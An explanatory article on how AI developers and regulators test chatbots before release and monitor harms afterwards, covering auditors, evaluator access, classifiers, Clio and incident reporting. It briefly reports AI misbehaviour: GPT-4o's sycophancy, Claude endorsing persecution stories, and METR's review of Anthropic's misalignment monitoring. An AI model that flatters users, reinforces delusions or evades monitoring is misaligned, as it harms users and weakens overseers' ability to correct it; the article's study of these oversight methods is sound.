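Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

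Auditors usually check whether a company follows its own procedures, while evaluators test the model. An auditor could correctly confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, even if none was large enough to detect a rare harm.

The US government can influence a model's release without a general testing law, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so calling government testing "voluntary" can be misleading. But it intervenes case by case, which doesn't give developers a fixed list of tests to pass.

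### The dispute over Britain's early access

Britain also relies on voluntary access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) often examines advanced models before release, but it has no testing law to enforce. Its influence comes from its expertise and its relationships with developers.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, but had reversed the request by 11 October 2026. The article is a Reuters story based on reporting by the *Telegraph*. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the details come from one newspaper.

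If the report is right, a decision made in Washington could have ended Britain's early access, even if the developers had wanted to continue. AISI could still have tested the models after release, but the public would already have been using them by the time it found any flaws. A power to demand access, like the EU's, gives a regulator more leverage, though a company given conflicting instructions by two governments might delay its release in Europe.

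### Which harms get official attention

The EU Code requires signatories to consider four risks for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's law and AISI's work have a similar emphasis, which is understandable because these harms could be catastrophic.

Privacy and public mental health appear in the Code only as examples of what companies should consider when they look for further risks. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. A leaked phone number is hard to fit into this definition because such leaks are not specific to advanced models. Even GPT-2 could reproduce people's contact details.

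Dangerous advice may more easily count as a systemic risk. The Code treats a model's number of users as a possible source of systemic risk, and a chatbot that reinforced delusions among a billion users could affect public mental health. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also mentions threats to fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. But a company would have to assess these risks only if it concluded that they were systemic, while it must assess the risk of cyberattacks in every case.

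China's standard has almost the opposite coverage. It includes privacy, health and inaccurate medical answers, though with few questions on each. Its list of 31 risks has no category for biological weapons or loss of control. The drafters based the standard on a technical document from February 2024, which had told developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. Bit Wise found that the drafters had removed this passage by May 2024.

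The emphasis on catastrophe leaves a gap because other institutions do little to measure ordinary harms before release. NIST's ARIA pilot made a start, but it was small and tested applications rather than the most capable models. Developers can be penalized under data protection law or sued after a model leaks personal data or gives an answer that leads to a death. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show before release how often such harms occur.

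### Access and time

An outsider who can only type messages into a finished chatbot can show that it fails, but may not be able to find out why, or whether a filter is hiding a fault in the model. The EU Code therefore tells signatories to give evaluators adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes:

- the model's internal activations and token probabilities;
- its written reasoning;
- the version with the fewest safeguards;
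- relevant training data and earlier test results.

With token probabilities, outside evaluators could measure memorisation or use importance sampling. They would also need production traffic, or an anonymised sample of it, to learn how often ordinary users send prompts that lead to harmful responses. The Code's list does not mention either.

The European Commission's AI Office is considering embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-level access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop asks whether this access should extend to internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. With the logs, evaluators could check whether a developer's graders had missed dangerous medical answers. They could also see personal conversations, so the company would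 need strict privacy controls.

Time is another constraint. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. In that time, five experts reading for seven hours a day, at two minutes per reply, would get through 21,000 replies. If they found no harm, the upper bound on its rate would be about 14 per 100,000. AI graders could read far more, but the evaluators would need to spend part of the 20 days checking the graders.

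### Independence and the right to publish

Developers often choose their evaluators and control what they can see. An evaluator that depends on a developer for future contracts or early access to future models has a reason to soften its criticism. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The November call also raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and making them wait before taking certain jobs.

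Independence is less useful if the developer can suppress the result. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five evaluators independently has a 70% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

A company that hired all five could therefore usually show a clean report by publishing only the most favourable one. The public could guard against this if companies had to announce each evaluation before it began and disclose it afterwards.

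Evaluators still need to keep some findings secret, such as a working jailbreak that gets a model to give weapons instructions, or a user's personal data. The Commission is considering when developers could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate that the missing material affects its conclusions.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

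METR agreed with the conclusion, but its explanation has different consequences for more capable models. If good safeguards keep the risk low, a more capable model might be equally safe with the same safeguards, but if the models are just not capable enough to do much damage, the argument that the risk is low gets weaker with each improvement. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

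The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date of Anthropic's claim. That was soon enough to inform decisions about later models, but too late to check the models it covered before their release. It also concerned catastrophic misalignment, so it provides little evidence of how often a chatbot gives out the wrong dose.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The main argument for mandatory outside testing is that developers are otherwise judging their own products. Even careful staff can miss a problem they have no test for, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy, or give too much weight to good results. These mistakes may harm people who never chose to use the chatbot, such as the Spanish engineer. Voluntary testing also depends on continued cooperation, and the British dispute suggests that outsiders could lose access quickly.

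Compulsory tests could also produce results that are comparable between companies, unlike the rates in system cards. A regulator could give every developer's model the same hidden questions and use the same grader. However, it would have to keep changing the questions, because companies would soon train their models to pass.

Critics of compulsory testing can cite the Chinese pass marks as a case where government approval may reassure the public far more than a test of 1,000 questions justifies. Detailed rules can also fill safety staff's time with paperwork, favour companies that can afford large compliance teams and keep methods in use after researchers have improved on them. Giving more outsiders access to a model that has no safeguards increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it, so the EU Code requires security measures for evaluations.

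There may also be too few evaluators. Suppose ten companies each release six models a year, and an outside team spends 20 business days per model on each of the EU's four specified risks. This would take 4,800 team-days a year, or about 22 full-time teams. For comparison, the AI Office selected 20 organisations for its workshop on evaluators' qualifications. The exception for comparably safe models would reduce the workload, but evaluations longer than 20 days would increase it.

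Delaying a release can also cause harm, though it isn't obvious whether it causes more than it prevents. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, flagged replies with unsafe help on self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 turns. If those rates had applied to all of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, a four-week delay would have allowed about 950,000 more such replies. But flagged hate content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000, so on the same assumption the delay would have prevented more than 15 million hateful replies. The self-harm replies could be much more serious, and a regulator would have had to compare the two harms before knowing either rate for certain.

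The case for compulsory outside testing before release is therefore strongest for potentially catastrophic harms, because a delay of weeks matters little by comparison and specialists can test for dangerous capabilities directly. For rare everyday harms, a narrower duty might achieve more. Developers could be required to publish their forecasts with exact counts and denominators, and to let an independent team regrade a random sample of replies, including some that the company's grader had marked as safe. This would be faster than a full outside evaluation and would make it harder to report a misleadingly low rate. It would still miss harms that neither the company nor the independent team had thought to look for.

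## Monitoring after release

Some rare harms will get past every pre-release test. After release, software may flag a harmful reply as the model writes it, or a grader may find it later in a random sample. The user may complain, or the conversation may reach a researcher, a reporter or a lawyer. But many harmful replies go undetected, such as a wrong dose that nobody recognises as wrong.

### Classifiers on live traffic

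A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that sorts text into categories and needs little enough computing power to run on huge numbers of conversations. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses one to detect possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on self-harm. When it detects either, a banner directs the user to helplines. This classifier responds to signs of distress, whether or not the model's reply was harmful.

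Other classifiers check the reply itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that analyse the model's activations when the subject is sensitive and can stop an unsafe answer before the model finishes it. For GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power.

*Clio*, a paper from Anthropic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), checks the company's own classifiers. An AI model scored a random sample of conversations for worrying content, and the researchers compared its scores with the classifiers' flags, topic by topic. The scores and flags mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often wrongly flagged CVs, apparently because they contain personal details, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They flagged only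 31% of conversations in a group of unrestricted role-plays on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Some of these apparent errors could be the scoring model's own. A missed conversation also didn't necessarily contain a harmful reply, since the model answering the user might have refused.

A classifier can only look for harms that its developer has thought of, and some harms are hard to recognise from the text. Software can easily spot a phone number in a reply, but the text alone doesn't show whether the number belongs to a pharmacy or a stranger.

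Danger can also build up across separate conversations. A user might say on Monday that they intend to hurt someone, then ask an ordinary-looking question on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. In difficult internal tests that spanned several conversations, the update improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. So far, the notes cover only these subjects.

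### How long detection takes

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and a harm occurs in one per million, or ten a day. If the developer carefully grades a random 1% of conversations, it will find one case every ten days on average. If it instead runs a classifier on every conversation and the classifier catches 80% of cases, it will find about eight a day. But if the classifier also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day.

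The developer can combine the two by grading everything the classifier flags and a random sample of the rest.

| Method | Careful gradings a day | Real cases found a day | Time to ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 days |
| All flagged conversations | 10,000 | 8 | 30 hours |
| All flagged, plus 90,000 of the rest | 100,000 | 8.02 | 30 hours |

The combined method takes no more grading than the random sample but finds 80 times as many cases. Because it over-represents suspicious conversations, a developer who divided the cases found by the conversations graded would report about 8 per 100,000, when the true rate is 0.1 per 100,000.

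Reweighting corrects this. Each case counts for more if the developer was less likely to grade it:

estimated number of harmful conversations = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the cases found,

where πᵢ is the chance that the developer would grade conversation i. A flagged case has a weight of 1, because the developer grades every flagged conversation. The developer grades about 0.9% of the others, so an unflagged case has a weight of about 111. In 100 days, the developer would find 800 flagged cases and, on average, 1.8 unflagged ones:

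800 × 1 + 1.8 × 111 ≈ 1,000,

which is the true number. The standard error is about 15% of the total, compared with 32% for the purely random sample.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the two or so unflagged cases. The developer has a 16% chance of finding none of them in 100 days and estimating 800. The random part is still worth keeping because the classifier may entirely miss a new kind of harm. The developer would then find that harm only through the random part, at a rate of one case every 11 days.

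The figures in the table are calculated as if the careful grader made no mistakes. Even one false alarm per 100,000 conversations would produce ten false alarms for every real case in the random sample.

### What users and outsiders notice

Users can give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users who had sent messages Claude drafted later said they regretted it. A developer that investigated only thumbs-down ratings would miss many of these cases.

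As in a staged release, users can't report a wrong dose if they don't realise it's wrong, and a person whose phone number is leaked may not be a user. Anthropic has a procedure for safety concerns from third parties as well as users, but an outsider has to work out which company to contact.

Outside testers can check a released chatbot without the developer's permission. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had testers tell Claude they were in crisis. Claude offered crisis resources and kept to this response when testers pushed back or changed the subject, though it could also state incorrect information confidently. But such a team can't send enough messages to find one-in-a-million harms.

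Journalists hear from people whom a developer might never hear from, such as the Spanish engineer who got calls meant for pharmacies. They tend to report the most striking cases, so nobody can calculate a rate from their stories. Lawsuits can make whole conversations public, but only after somebody has been harmed and found a lawyer. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court had combined multiple cases involving ChatGPT into one Californian proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. It asked people to reserve judgement because initial filings may leave out important facts.

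### Users in distress and harmful replies

Much of the public discussion of ChatGPT and mental health relies on figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). These figures describe users' messages but don't measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies. The last column of the table adds the rates of harmful replies that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4.

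| Subject | Users showing signs in a given week | Messages showing signs, per 100,000 | Harmful replies by GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 10 | 5.2 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 50 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 30 | 32.1 |

In the second row, the share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, and the same share would be at least 1.35 million.

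These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress or made it worse. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many in crisis. False alarms may also have inflated the estimates.

Dividing the last column by the one before it does not give the share of distressed messages that received a harmful reply. The two columns come from different periods and cover different models, and a reply can encourage dependence in a user who has shown no sign of it. The division gives 7% for self-harm but an impossible 107% for emotional reliance.

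To measure how well a chatbot treats people in distress, a developer would have to count harmful replies among the messages that show distress. OpenAI came close to this in October 2025. It estimated that, in production traffic, the updated GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of its policies by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. It also reported a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm. But it did not give the rates before and after, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. At mid-2025 volume, with 0.05% of messages showing suicidal thoughts, the first would leave about 45,000 substandard replies a day and the second about 4,500. Many substandard replies are also not dangerous, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

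The GPT-5.6 card forecast that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6. These rates cover all conversations, so they don't measure how many users were in distress.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. This figure measures risk rather than actual harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what the user went on to believe or do. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because the models changed or because different people gave feedback.

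The size of these groups limits what human reviewers can do. Spending five minutes on each of 1.35 million users a week would take about 2,800 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a much narrower scheme, in which an adult user can nominate someone for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Software detects possible cases, and trained staff review each one before an alert goes out, ideally within an hour. The alert contains no part of the conversation.

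### Studying conversations without reading them

Classifiers and graders look for known harms. To find unexpected ones, somebody has to look through conversations more broadly, which would mean reading users' private messages. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to avoid this. It works in five steps:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
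2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. Another check removes any description that still contains private information.

Analysts using Clio see only its descriptions and statistics. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio identified the right topics 94% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a day with 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900.

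Clio can reveal patterns that are invisible in any one conversation. It found a network of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. After giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems. For safety investigations like these, Anthropic removes some of the privacy steps, including the minimum group size, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

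Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If the minimum group size were 50, a harm that occurred once in a million conversations would need a sample of about 50 million conversations to form a group. Even then, the group might not form, because a summary such as "user asks about medicine for a feverish child" is the same whether the model gave the right dose or the wrong one.

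Privacy protection also makes mistakes harder to find. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool to ask their own questions, each about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The groups practised on WildChat, the public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic reported that a privacy audit found no violations, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio can leak private information despite its protections, and they doubt that the audit ruled this out.

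### Conversations that developers can't study

Published harm rates usually leave out part of a developer's traffic. OpenAI's exclude Temporary Chats, business accounts and users who haven't consented. Anthropic's published Clio results exclude business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through other companies' software. Its safety investigations cover some of the traffic from such software, but not conversations from trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, which Anthropic doesn't keep.

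These gaps can bias a rate. People may well choose a Temporary Chat because they want to ask about something sensitive. Suppose a developer can study 70% of conversations and finds 4 harmful replies per 100,000, while the rate in the other 30% is 12. The overall rate is then

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 per 100,000,

which is 60% higher than the published figure. A larger sample of the same 70% would not reveal this.

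Retention rules also limit what a developer can learn later. If a developer learns of a new kind of failure in June, it can search conversations from May only if it still has them. A classifier that runs during the conversation does not need long-term storage, but it can only look for harms known at the time.

The developer of a downloadable model doesn't see users' conversations with it. A clinic that runs such a model on its own computers could monitor them, but it would have far fewer conversations to check for rare mistakes. Ten clinics that each saw one wrong dose might all treat it as a fluke unless they had somewhere to report it.

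### Incident reports and drug safety

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These include incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, so a single death from a wrong dose recommended by a chatbot could qualify. The developer would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the chatbot.

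California's SB 53 also provides for incident reports, but the law focuses on catastrophic risks, so the same death would probably fall outside it. According to the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide how to sort incident reports and needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. China's national cybersecurity standards body has issued practical guidelines for responding to security incidents in generative AI services, MLex reports in *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents*.

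Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news reports, are useful for learning what kinds of failure are possible. They can't show how common a failure is, because most cases never reach the news and the entries don't record how many people used the product safely.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but regulators don't know how many cases go unreported and often don't know how many people took the drug. Fifty reports could stand for 500 cases if one case in ten leads to a report, or 5,000 if one in a hundred does. Drug-safety researchers therefore often compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio is

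PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)],

where a is the number of reports of a particular harm from one product and b is the number of other reports about that product. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other products.

Suppose 30 of 200 reports about one chatbot concern wrong doses, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about its competitors. The ratio of these proportions is 0.15/0.05 = 3, which would be a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chatbot is three times as dangerous. A news story about one wrong dose can prompt dozens of people to report similar cases, and a product with few other complaints will have a high ratio even if its dose errors are no more common.

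Chatbot developers could solve part of this problem more easily than drug companies, because they know how many replies each hosted model has given. If they published those counts, outsiders could calculate the number of harms reported per billion replies, although no one would know what share of harms gets reported.

### From an incident to a new test

When a developer confirms a problem, the quickest remedy is usually to change the system prompt or add a filter. A filter that stops a chatbot giving out one engineer's phone number won't stop it giving out someone else's. Retraining can have a broader effect but takes longer. The developer can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of its release.

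Some remedies restrict particular users or conversations. OpenAI has redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it can make GPT-6 Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Companies also ban accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of them, and Anthropic overturned 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed. At that rate, about 1.2 million of all the bans would be mistaken, but wrongly banned users are probably more likely to appeal, so the true number may be much lower. The bans cover every kind of rule-breaking, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure harmful replies.

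A fix is more likely to last if developers also turn the incident into a test. Anthropic has new models continue, from the middle, real conversations about suicide or self-harm that users shared through its Feedback button. Older models had sometimes handled these conversations badly, so the test shows whether a new model can recover from a bad start. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. OpenAI likewise tests for factual errors using conversations in which users reported them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), the new GPT-5.6 Sol had an error rate about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on these prompts. Part of that gain may come from choosing prompts on which earlier models had failed.

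The same card shows that a new test and live monitoring can give different results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the difference. Those experiments could have missed a small increase if they included too few replies. Detecting a rise from 4 to 5 harmful replies per 100,000, with 80% power, would take about 7 million replies from each model.

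OpenAI's work on mental health gives some idea of how long larger repairs take. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was developing better tests for emotional distress. It released an improved model on 3 October and later that month expanded its standard tests for new models to cover emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide.

Safeguard failures in long conversations took longer to address. By early September 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). By late October it had a set of difficult long conversations to test for this, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on them. In May 2026, eight months after the acknowledgement, OpenAI introduced the safety summaries, which extended the protection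 across separate conversations. These intervals start when OpenAI spoke publicly about a problem, so they exclude the time users had already been getting harmful replies.
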